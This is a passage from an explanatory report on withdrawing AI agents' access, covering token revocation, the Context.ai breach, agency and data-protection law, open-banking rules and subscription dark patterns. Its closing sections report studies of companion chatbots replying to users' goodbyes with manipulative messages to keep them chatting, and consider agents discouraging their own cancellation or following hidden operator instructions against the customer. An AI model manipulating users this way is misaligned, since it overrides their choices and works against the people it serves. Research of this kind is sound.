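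The Agent Client Protocol, a shared standard for connecting code editors to agents, defines a logout request and makes the agent responsible for invalidating stored tokens "as appropriate". An agent could claim to comply by deleting the file that holds the token or by cancelling the grant. The user sees a login screen in either case and can't tell from it whether the grant was cancelled.

### Context.ai and the Vercel breach

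In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems. The attack began at Context.ai, a much smaller company that made AI tools. According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker used Context.ai's access to take over a Vercel employee's Google account and moved from there into Vercel's systems. The attacker then read settings that some Vercel customers had stored there, including keys and passwords they had not marked as sensitive.

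Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes how the small company got this access. In June 2025 it released the AI Office Suite, a workspace where agents built documents and could act in people's other applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings apparently permitted. In March 2026 an attacker broke into the servers behind the product and probably took some users' OAuth tokens.

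The break-in may have started with malware on a Context.ai employee's computer. The security firm Hudson Rock found that the malware stole the employee's credentials in February, after the employee searched for cheating tools for the game Roblox. Trend Micro treats this as the confirmed starting point, but Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the link unconfirmed. Trend Micro first estimated that the intrusion lasted 22 months, then corrected this to about two.

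The public evidence doesn't show that this grant was forgotten, although commentators have used the case to warn about forgotten grants. Vercel describes Context.ai as a tool "used by a Vercel employee", and Context.ai says only that the employee signed up. Neither statement shows whether the employee was still using it in March. The Office Suite was still running when the attacker took the tokens, and it had launched only the previous June, so the grant was at most about nine months old. The stolen token would have worked whether or not the employee had opened the product that week, and an unused grant carries that risk without any benefit.

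Context.ai detected the intrusion in March, told one customer and shut the product down. It says it learned only on 19 April, from Vercel and its own further investigation, that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens. Its users therefore had no warning for several weeks that they should revoke anything. Neither Vercel nor Wiz assumed that closing the product had ended its access. On 19 April Vercel urged Google administrators and account owners to check for the Context.ai app immediately, and Wiz published steps for finding out whether each user's token was still active.

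People withdrawing Context.ai's access needed to look for more than one app. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reports that Context.ai's browser extension held a second grant, with its own identifier, that could read files in a user's Google Drive. Google removed the extension from its store on 27 March. Removal stops new installations but doesn't by itself cancel existing permissions. Organizations also had to look in more than one place. Wiz gives separate instructions for Google, Microsoft's login system and Okta, a company that manages workplace logins.

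Vercel warned customers that deleting a project or account would not remove the risk, because exposed keys might still open their other systems. It told them to replace the keys first, and the same advice applies to anyone closing an account. One customer reported that OpenAI sent a leaked-key warning on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the incident, about a key that the customer said existed only at Vercel. Trend Micro stresses that this is a single report, but recommends treating such warnings as urgent.

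Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told The Hacker News that attackers had used the same method against other vendors, including Salesloft Drift and Gainsight. They break into a small software company and collect the tokens it holds for its customers. Agent platforms are good targets because each holds many tokens with broad permissions. A person who removes an unused agent from their accounts no longer depends on the security of its maker's servers.

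### Keeping credentials with an intermediary

Some systems keep credentials with an intermediary instead of giving them to the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys such systems. In MiniScope, the agent sends its requests through a go-between and never sees a reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a precise description of an action, such as sending a particular message to a particular address. A custodian that holds the credentials checks that the request matches the approval and then carries it out. Because the agent has no credentials to copy, a user who wants to leave can tell the intermediary to stop accepting its requests.

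Auth0's Token Vault is a commercial version. It stores the refresh tokens and gives the agent a separate, limited token for each service, so the user can disconnect GitHub and keep the calendar working. Auth0 says revoking access in the vault invalidates every downstream token. The vault can stop supplying new tokens at once. But as the 9:05 example shows, an access token already in use may keep working, depending on the service that accepts it.

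The user must now trust the intermediary, and may eventually have to leave that too. A good intermediary gives the user one list of connections and one place to end them, but a hidden one adds another company that may hold the user's access. The Office Suite's agents, for example, reached people's applications through another outside service, which Context.ai's *Security Update* does not name. No intermediary can recall data, since, as Zhou and Zhang note, a cached result can outlive the agent's access to its source.

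Services now often cannot tell an agent's actions from the user's own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South and others, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls for each agent to prove that it acts on someone's behalf while remaining identifiable as separate from that person. A service could then list the agent and cut it off without signing the user out. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, found few documented deployments in which a person could reliably trace an agent's important actions, limit them to what the person had delegated, and contest them afterwards.

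### Access that an agent has passed on

An agent may pass its permission to other agents, some of them at other companies, and then it is not obvious who should lose access when the user withdraws permission. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) addresses this with a graph in which arrows run from whoever gives a permission to the agent that receives it. The arrows begin at a root, which is a source of authority that services already trust, such as the user. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of valid arrows leads to it from a root.

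For a graph *G*, reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have such a path. If someone withdraws the arrow *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

where the backslash means "without". In words, these are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it.

Simpler rules can revoke too much or too little. Revoking the receiving agent and everything below it can cut off a shared agent that also has permission from somebody else. Revoking only within one company's systems can miss agents that another company runs. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph and replayed 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single grant of permission. The first rule revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and it cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where that agent had other valid permission. The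 one-company rule was exact in 49.0% of cases and missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another company.

VERA's own rule scored 100%, which means little because the rule was also the standard used for scoring. The tests of its signed records are more informative. Each company signs the permissions it gives and accepts, so others can check a revocation without asking a central authority. The checking software rejected all 500 revocations from parties with no right to make them, and all 260 records that left out a surviving permission.

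A person leaving a platform usually withdraws several permissions at once, and an agent can wrongly keep access even when the software handles each withdrawal correctly on its own. Suppose a user has authorized a travel agent and a calendar agent, and both have passed mailbox access to the same booking agent. If the user removes only one of them, the booking agent still has valid access through the other. If the user removes both, and the software works out each removal separately and combines the results, it revokes the travel and calendar agents but leaves the booking agent with access to the mailbox. To avoid this, the software has to remove both authorizations before checking which agents should keep access, or update its record of permissions after each removal.

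Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut of combining separate lists on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs with many shared agents. On average, it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The graphs were a stress test, so this figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would have the problem. The rule also works only where one valid source of permission is enough, so it would be wrong for an action that needs two people's approval. Liu and colleagues don't cover how each service is notified of a revocation, and without that notice a correct list of agents has no effect.

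### Shorter tokens and faster notice

How long old access lasts depends mainly on the lifetime of a token and the time the news takes to arrive. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for it with the formula

*v* × (TTL + *δ*),

where *v* is the rate at which the agent acts, TTL ("time to live") is how long a credential stays valid, and *δ* is the delay before the revocation arrives. The delay counts in full because a service that hasn't yet heard may issue one more token. For an agent that fetches 100 messages a minute, with 60-minute tokens and a 5-minute delay, the worst case is 100 × 65, or 6,500 messages. With 5-minute tokens and a 1-minute delay, it falls to 600.

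Shortening the life of tokens is the easier change because each service can do it alone, and Lodderstedt and colleagues listed it as an option in 2013. It creates more traffic, since a 5-minute token needs about 12 renewals an hour instead of one, and a fault in the server that issues tokens interrupts every agent sooner. Short-lived tokens are also harder to use for long tasks, which, according to South's paper, can outlast the first token and need a safe way to renew it. Shortening a token's life doesn't end the platform's access if the refresh token still works, because the platform keeps renewing.

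For faster notice, the server that issued the tokens would have to notify every server that accepts them when a user cancels a grant. Those servers would then refuse even a self-contained token before it expired. RFC 7009 mentions the possibility of such messages but does not define them. Employers can already centralize part of this process. South's paper recommends single sign-on, where one company login opens many services, together with SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across them. A person with a private mailbox, a bank account and four shopping accounts has no administrator to do this, so a central signal would help only if those unrelated companies agreed to act on it.

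None of this works for an agent that logs in through a browser as the user. According to South's paper, such agents bypass the controls built around authorized apps. A revocation message also could not identify the agent separately from the user. The user still has to change the password and end the session by hand on each service.

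## Laws on ending an agent's authority

Cancelling a token or changing a password stops a service from accepting the agent, but it doesn't settle who pays for an order the agent already placed or whether the platform may keep using mail it has already copied. Agency law, which courts developed for human agents such as brokers and shop managers, covers the order, and data protection law covers the copied mail. The rules on sharing bank data come closest to a working system for ending an outsider's access to someone's account.

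### Dismissing a human agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, and can commit that person to contracts. Actual authority is the permission the principal has given. The principal can normally revoke it at any time, even after promising not to, although the agent may then sue for breach of contract. The main exception is authority given as security, for example to a lender. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, a revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it.

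Apparent authority arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has permission to act. A principal who dismisses an agent privately can therefore still owe money for a deal the agent makes later, if the third party doesn't know about the dismissal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Drew v Nunn, an English case from 1879. A man had let a trader treat his wife as authorized to buy on his credit. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but the trader didn't know and kept supplying her. The court made the husband pay for the goods.

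A user could be liable for an AI agent's purchases even after dismissing it. Suppose a café owner writes to a coffee roaster that an agent will place the orders, and pays the first two invoices. The owner later dismisses the agent in its app, but a sub-agent on another server still has an order waiting, and the next day it buys $600 of beans. If a court applied the rule for human agents, the owner would owe the $600, because the roaster relied on the owner's letter and had no notice of the dismissal. The owner would not owe it if they had emailed the roaster when they dismissed the agent.

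The owner would be in a stronger position if the order had gone to a roaster they had never dealt with. An agent can't create apparent authority by saying it acts for someone, because the seller's belief in the agent's authority has to come from the principal. An order placed through a login that the owner set up for the agent is harder to judge. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether presenting a credential could count as a statement by the principal, including when the credential overstates what the principal allowed.

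Someone leaving a platform should tell both the agent and the businesses it has dealt with that its authority has ended. The agent's activity record is a good place to find the names of those businesses.

### When the agent is software

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because only a person or an organization can be one. Blycha and colleagues note that no AI system yet has legal personhood, and the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

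This probably hurts the café owner. Although there is no apparent authority without a legal agent, courts tend to attribute what a tool does directly to whoever deployed it. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a Singapore court held a company to trades that its algorithm had made, whether or not any human had foreseen them. Most US states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviews what it does.

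However, the companies in those two cases were running the software themselves and hadn't tried to dismiss it. If an agent running on a platform's servers keeps buying things after its user has dismissed it, it is acting against the user's wishes on a machine the user doesn't control. A court could make the platform, which is a legal person, bear the loss. It could also consider only whether the roaster had notice of the dismissal, and make the user pay first and then pursue the platform. The law hasn't settled this, and the platform will probably try to put the loss on the user through its terms of service.

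Sub-agents add to the uncertainty. A human agent needs the principal's permission to delegate authority, except for routine acts that need no judgment. That rule doesn't govern software, but Blycha and colleagues argue that the reason for it applies even more strongly to AI agents, because they can create sub-agents faster than anyone could review them.

Blycha and colleagues propose a system that delivers the notice automatically. A public registry would record each agent and link it to a responsible person. Before every act, the other business's software would check the agent's credential. A revocation would cancel that credential and those of all its sub-agents, and the system would notify the other businesses. A business that missed the message could rely on the credential only until it expired. A business that went ahead after a failed check would struggle to show that its reliance was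 reasonable. The system would also record when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so a court could measure the gap.

The idea is sound, but the researchers are promoting their own design and have not yet measured how well it works. The registry protects people only against businesses that join. Whether an entry counts as notice to everyone else would depend on new legislation. The design could also work against consumers, because a revocation takes effect only after any notice periods in the contract have run. Large companies can negotiate those periods, but a consumer would probably have to accept whatever the platform wrote.

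### Withdrawing consent under the GDPR

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what a platform may do with personal data. Under Article 7(3), people can withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example of a ticket seller that breaks this rule by collecting consent online with a click but making people phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw it. By the same standard, a platform that obtains consent with three taps shouldn't make people write to its support team to withdraw it.

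Withdrawing consent affects only later use of the data. If an agent summarized someone's mail in September with valid consent and the person withdrew it in October, the September summarizing remains lawful, although the person may then have a right to have the summary erased.

Article 7(3) applies only when a company relies on consent, which is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Another ground covers whatever a company needs to do to perform a contract with the person, and a platform that reads a mailbox to write the digest its user ordered will probably rely on that one. The user then has no consent to withdraw and has to end the service, or that part of it, and Article 7(3) doesn't require this to be as easy as signing up. Clicking "Allow" on Google's permission page gives the platform technical access but doesn't determine its legal ground, which the platform's privacy notice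 should state.

Under the Board's guidance, improving a service or targeting advertisements generally doesn't count as necessary for a contract. A platform that trains models on people's mail would therefore need consent or another legal ground, such as its own legitimate interests. If it relies on legitimate interests, people can object to the use instead of withdrawing consent.

Health details, religious beliefs and political opinions have extra legal protection. A contract alone doesn't justify using them, and the usual legal ground is explicit consent. Most mailboxes contain such information, so a platform may need consent for some messages but not others in the same inbox, and a single disconnect button can't show which messages need it. The user also can't consent for the friends and relatives who wrote some of those messages.

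### The US rule on bank data

Bank data sharing is a better model than either body of law because its rules give duties to both the bank that holds the account and the outside company that wants the data. In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles people to their financial data in electronic form. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule in October 2024 to put this into practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule covers banks with at least $850 million in assets and some other companies, and the data includes 24 months of transactions.

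If the rule were in force and someone authorized a budgeting agent, the company behind the agent could collect their bank data for at most a year before needing a new authorization. It could collect, use and keep only what it reasonably needed to provide the service they had asked for, so it could not sell the data or use it for targeted advertising.

If they changed their mind in June, the company would have to provide a free way to revoke that was as easy to use as the original authorization. It would have to stop collecting their data and notify the bank, any data aggregator (a company that relays data between banks and apps) and anyone else it had given the data to. It would also have to stop using and keeping the data it already had, unless it still reasonably needed it for the service they requested. Little should fall under that exception for someone who has left completely. A company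 that offers several services might argue otherwise, and the rule lists preventing fraud and improving the requested product among the permitted uses.

A bank may also let customers revoke access through the bank itself. If a customer does so, the bank must notify the outside company, which then has the same duties to stop. This is the strongest part of the rule because the bank has no interest in keeping the agent.

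None of these duties is currently enforceable. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Section 1033 Rule on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) reports that industry participants sued within hours of the rule's release. The CFPB later decided to reconsider the rule and asked the court for more time. A federal court in Kentucky suspended the compliance dates on 29 October 2025, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*. Dodd Frank Update's *Court grants CFPB request to stay data privacy rule compliance dates* (2025) reports that the suspension lasts until one year after the litigation ends. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes the rule as existing "on paper, but not in practice". The first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

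The CFPB has since written a replacement. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported in August that the proposal had gone to the White House office that reviews federal regulations and that its contents were still unpublished. These reviews normally take at most 90 days, which would have ended by early November, but the office can extend them. Publication would only open a public comment period, so a binding replacement is some way off. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the duties on outside companies to survive in some form.

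For AI agents, the most important open question is who may request data for a consumer. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) explains that the statute covers consumers and their "agents, trustees, or representatives", and that the 2024 rule interpreted "representative" to include any third party the consumer authorized. The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) reopened that interpretation and received 13,989 comments. According to Goodwin's *Nearly 14,000 Voices Weigh In* (2025), banking trade groups argued in theirs that the word implies a fiduciary, someone legally required to put the consumer's interests first, and that a click in an app is therefore not enough.

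This has some merit, because an agent that can empty an account should owe its user loyalty. But the revocation and deletion duties apply only to companies that qualify under the rule, so if the CFPB excluded agent platforms, their users would lose those protections as well as the right to connect the platforms. Some would probably keep sharing their passwords, which is the hardest kind of access to withdraw.

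The CFPB may also let banks charge for data. According to a June analysis cited in PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, the agency was considering fees after a certain number of free requests. Such fees would most affect agents that check balances all day.

### Dashboards in the UK, the EU and Australia

Other countries already have such systems. In the United Kingdom, the largest banks provide a dashboard that lists every company with continuing access to a customer's accounts and lets the customer cut each one off. The companies that read the data also provide dashboards. Since 2022 these companies must ask customers to reconfirm their consent every 90 days and must stop collecting data from anyone who doesn't. A budgeting app that a customer has forgotten about therefore loses access within about three months. Access to a mailbox, by contrast, can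 last for years after the user has forgotten granting it.

UK banks also support variable recurring payments, in which a customer lets a company move money repeatedly within limits on each payment and on the monthly total. The customer can cancel at either the company or the bank. The largest banks must support these payments for transfers between a customer's own accounts. An agent could use them to move spare cash into savings without holding the customer's password.

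The EU's current payments directive lets customers withdraw their consent to a company's access to their accounts. Customers must also generally prove their identity to the bank again every 180 days for that access to continue. The directive doesn't require banks to provide a dashboard for managing this access, but a new Payment Services Regulation, on which EU lawmakers reached a political agreement in November 2025, is meant to add one.

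The UK and EU rules are weaker on data that a company has already collected. The company may store the data only to provide the service the customer requested, and data protection law governs the rest. The right to withdraw consent under Article 7(3) usually doesn't apply here, because the European Data Protection Board regards the contract as the main legal ground for these services. A customer who cuts off access on the bank's dashboard should still ask the company to delete its copies.

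Australia's Consumer Data Right has the clearest rules for ending access. An individual's consent lasts at most 12 months, and both the bank and the company that receives the data must provide a dashboard. Withdrawing consent through the company's dashboard takes effect immediately, and the company has two business days to act on a request made another way. It must then delete the data or remove whatever identifies the person, unless the law requires it to keep a record. Consent to collect data can be separate from consent to use it, so someone who stops the collection at the bank may still need to withdraw consent for the company to use the data it already holds.

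All three systems work because companies must register or get a licence before they connect, so the bank knows which company is asking. An agent that signs in with the customer's password doesn't appear on any dashboard.

### When banks block agents

In October 2026 several large US banks moved to restrict such agents' access to customer accounts. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let outside agents move money or pay bills, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not allow agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, although customers can still give some providers read-only access. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes, and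 wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

The banks' security worries have some basis. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that some banks have seen agents contact call centers or take actions that appeared independent of the user's instructions. Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. The scale of the problem is uncertain, though. Morgan Stanley blocks outside agents but told Mills it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, gets a daily count of blocked agents and said "it's not many".

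Banks also have money at stake, so they aren't neutral judges of which agents are safe. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, compared with 0.1% for the average US checking account. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined annual earnings.

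Blocking by a bank can help a customer who wants to leave an agent platform. If a person gave an agent their bank password, deleted the app and forgot the password was still stored, the bank may refuse the agent's next login even if the platform does nothing. This works only if the bank recognizes the agent, and the customer still has to change the password and request deletion.

The customer should also tell the bank. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a customer who gives someone a card or password is responsible for that person's transfers, even ones that exceed what the customer allowed, until the customer notifies the bank that the person no longer has permission. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) reports that transactions can't count as unauthorized if the customer shared the credentials,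 which is broadly right but omits the effect of notifying the bank. How the rule applies to AI is less clear. A platform company fits the word "person", but a bank may see an agent running on the customer's own computer as the customer.

When a bank blocks AI agents, it hurts customers who want to switch from one agent to another. Suppose an agent has read two years of a customer's bank transactions, and the customer switches to a rival they trust more. The new agent can't log in. It may get read-only access if the bank has approved its maker, but it can't pay the bills. The old platform may still have its copy of the transactions, so the block can preserve the advantage of the company the customer wanted to leave. The customer can do without an agent, change banks, or wait for the bank to build its own tools, as JPMorgan is doing.

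A control that lets customers cut off one agent and admit another is a way for them to revoke access, whereas a ban on every outside agent is the bank's own policy. The 2024 rule made this distinction for data by allowing banks to offer a revocation control, provided that it didn't discourage customers from sharing. No equivalent rule covers payments by agents. US regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu, though officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorize such systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers see potential for litigation.

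### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who may revoke | How | How fast | Data already taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | The principal | Tell the agent, and tell everyone who deals with it | When each of them has notice | No general rule |
| GDPR, where a platform relies on consent | The person who consented | By a method as easy as consenting | The use must stop, but Article 7(3) sets no deadline | Past use stays lawful; erasure is possible if no other legal ground applies |
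| US Regulation E | The account holder | Notify the bank that the person no longer has permission | Once the bank has notice | Not covered |
| US section 1033 rule (not enforced) | The customer | Through the outside company, or the bank if it offers a control | On receiving the request; authorization lasts one year at most | The company stops using and keeping it unless it still reasonably needs it for the requested service |
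| UK open banking | The customer | On the company's or the bank's dashboard | On cancellation; collection stops after 90 days without reconfirmation | Storage only for the requested service; data protection law covers the rest |
| EU payments directive | The customer | Through the company; not all banks have a dashboard | On withdrawal; the customer must generally prove their identity again every 180 days | As in the UK |
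| Australian Consumer Data Right | The customer | On the company's or the bank's dashboard, or by another simple method | At once on the company's dashboard, otherwise within two business days; 12 months at most for individuals | The company deletes it or removes whatever identifies the person, with legal exceptions |

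## Cancelling the subscription

Cutting off an agent's access doesn't stop the billing, because paid agent platforms usually sell subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines this kind of billing as any sales term that treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. A company that bills this way earns money from customers who mean to cancel but haven't yet, so it has a reason to make cancelling slow.

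*Staying at the Roach Motel* (Sheil, Acar and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 23 million card accounts in which people were more likely to cancel a subscription in a month when their bank replaced their card. A new card number interrupts the payments, so customers have to decide again whether they want the service, and some find they don't. Replacing a card is still a poor way to leave an agent platform, because card networks can pass the new number to merchants automatically and a company may treat a failed payment as a debt.

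### Easy to join, hard to leave

A dark pattern is interface design that benefits a company by pushing, steering or deceiving people into choices they would not otherwise make. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. Obstruction, the type that matters most when someone is leaving, means making an action harder than necessary to discourage people from taking it. Brignull called subscriptions that are easy to join but hard to leave "roach motels".

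Making cancellation difficult differs from a hard sell because the customer has already decided to leave. *Redesigning Trust* (2026), a paper on financial interfaces, treats it as manipulation of such customers.

Some extra steps are reasonable. A confirmation page protects people from a mistaken tap, or from someone else using their phone. A warning that the agent's scheduled tasks will stop is useful to a customer who had forgotten about them. Extra steps become obstruction when the customer has to read four such pages, or phone an office to end something they started with two taps.

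### Measuring how hard it is to cancel

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), the first large count of dark patterns, found them on 1,254 of about 11,000 shopping websites, or 11.1%. Only 31 sites had the type it called "Hard to Cancel". One of them promoted a buyers' club that members could "cancel anytime", but its terms of service required them to phone customer service. The study mostly missed cancellation barriers because its automated browser never bought anything, so it could detect them only on sites that described them in advance. The 31 sites are therefore a minimum.

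In January and February 2023, Sheil and colleagues posed as five customers, living in Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Texas and California, and took out 67 real subscriptions to 34 news websites. They recorded their screens as they subscribed and cancelled, and counted the clicks that moved them from one page or step to the next.

| Customer's location (local sites) | Average clicks to join | Average clicks to cancel | Sites that made an offer to stay |
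|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.1 | 5.1 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 3.0 | 4.9 | 56% |
| United Kingdom | 3.3 | 5.4 | 50% |
| Texas | 3.5 | 6.0 | 78% |
| California | 3.5 | 5.7 | 78% |

The gap may be larger than it looks, because these averages count only clicks and so leave out the hardest cases, where users have to cancel by phone. They also leave out the clicks needed to answer exit surveys, which most of the US sites made compulsory.

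Individual sites varied more than countries did. Bloomberg took three clicks to join and ten to leave, and customers had to cancel through a chatbot. The Wall Street Journal let the Californian customer cancel online in five clicks but required the Texan to phone. California required online cancellation for people who had subscribed online, and Texas had no equivalent law. The Journal already had an online process and chose who could use it, though one newspaper's practice can't prove that the law caused the difference.

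In early 2024, officials from 27 authorities checked 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2024), which enforces US consumer protection law, reported that nearly 76% used at least one possible dark pattern and nearly 67% used more than one. The most common were sneaking, which hides or delays information that could affect a purchase, and interface interference, such as preselecting options that favor the company. The 76% is not comparable with the 11.1% from 2019, because the officials looked only at subscription sellers and used a broader list of patterns. They didn't decide whether any of the designs broke the law.

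Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of AI subscriptions. The nearest work is *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, which lists 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots. According to a Social Science Research Council summary, the researchers drew the list from earlier literature, so it can't show how often chatbots use any of them. Judging by what Sheil and colleagues spent, repeating the news-site study on 20 agent platforms would take a few hundred dollars in subscriptions and about two months of one person's time.

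### Amazon Prime

The cancellation process for Prime, Amazon's paid membership, is unusually well documented because the FTC sued over it in 2023. According to Courthouse News's report on the complaint, joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling took six clicks across four pages with 15 options. During cancellation, Amazon redirected people to pages offering discounts and the choice of turning off automatic renewal instead.

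Amazon internally called its cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's epic about the Trojan War. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that the main purpose of the process was to stop people from cancelling, and that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected simpler designs because they hurt profits.

Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced a new cancellation process, according to internal documents that the news site Insider obtained in 2022. If the new process caused the whole drop, about 14 of every 100 people who would have left kept paying. The figure compares cancellations before and after, so other factors may have contributed, and a few people may have stayed because they were glad to get a discount. This is one of the few public figures on how much a company gains by making cancellation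 harder.

After complaints from European consumer groups, Amazon gave customers in the EU a two-click cancellation in July 2022, but kept the more complicated Iliad process for Americans. It revised the US process in April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued, but the agency still counted five clicks on a computer and six on a phone, according to MediaPost.

Amazon settled with the FTC for $2.5 billion in September 2025, a few days into the trial. Goodwin's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) lists a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. Two executives whom the FTC had also sued paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years. FOX 13's *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges* reports that some customers qualified for automatic refunds of up to $51 and that more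 than 30 million others could file claims.

The order also requires Amazon to make cancelling as simple as joining and available by the same method, with an outside monitor checking compliance (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon must also give customers a clear button for declining Prime, and Consumers' Checkbook's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion in Historic FTC Settlement* adds that the button can't read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Mathur and colleagues had earlier found 169 examples of wording that makes people feel foolish for refusing.

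Amazon admitted no wrongdoing and maintained that it had always followed the law. Because it settled, no jury decided whether six clicks were too many, so other companies have no ruling to compare their own practices against. The case was also slow. EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025) notes that EPIC, a US privacy group, and its partners had highlighted the same practices more than four years earlier.

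### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

Amazon's pages showed everyone roughly the same text, but a chatbot can respond to what each person writes, and some already do this to keep people talking.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. On each of six apps, they had a language model play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times per app, and they sorted the replies to the goodbyes by hand. On the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

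The researchers then tested whether such replies work. Their analysis included 1,161 US adults, who each chatted with a GPT-4 companion named Jessie for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. Jessie then gave one of six replies at random, and the person could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

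| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
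| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the polite one, though not because they were enjoying themselves. They answered the unfinished sentence out of curiosity and the more forceful replies out of anger. In 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if the chatbot had feelings.

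The most effective reply, the unfinished sentence, also did the company the least harm. People who read it were no more inclined to quit the app than people who read a polite goodbye. Competition is unlikely to get rid of the tactic, because customers probably won't punish a chatbot for making them curious, though they may punish one for begging.

These experiments measured minutes of chat and did not involve cancelling a subscription. The participants were paid volunteers with no history with Jessie and no money at stake. De Freitas and colleagues reasonably infer from how early the replies appeared that they are part of the apps' normal behavior. This doesn't show that any company wrote them on purpose, since a model trained on romantic fiction might produce them without being told to.

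### Cancelling with an agent that can argue back

An agent that someone has used for six months knows a lot about them, and it could use that knowledge to discourage them from leaving. If they tell it to cancel its own paid plan, it could reply that the Monday digest will stop, that a $90 claim with an airline is still open, and that the next month is half price. Each statement may be true and even useful, but the agent has chosen them from everything it knows about the user, and it can come up with another each time the user says no.

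The platform can also instruct the agent to discourage cancellation. Companies steer their assistants with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see, and developers train models to give these priority over what the user asks for. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies assistants that do harm through fluent advice because their own operator has set them against the customer. The researchers tested 15 models from five families to see whether an auditor could detect this from the outside. No public evidence shows that Muse, Instinct or any other personal agent has instructions to discourage cancellation, but users would have difficulty finding out if one did.

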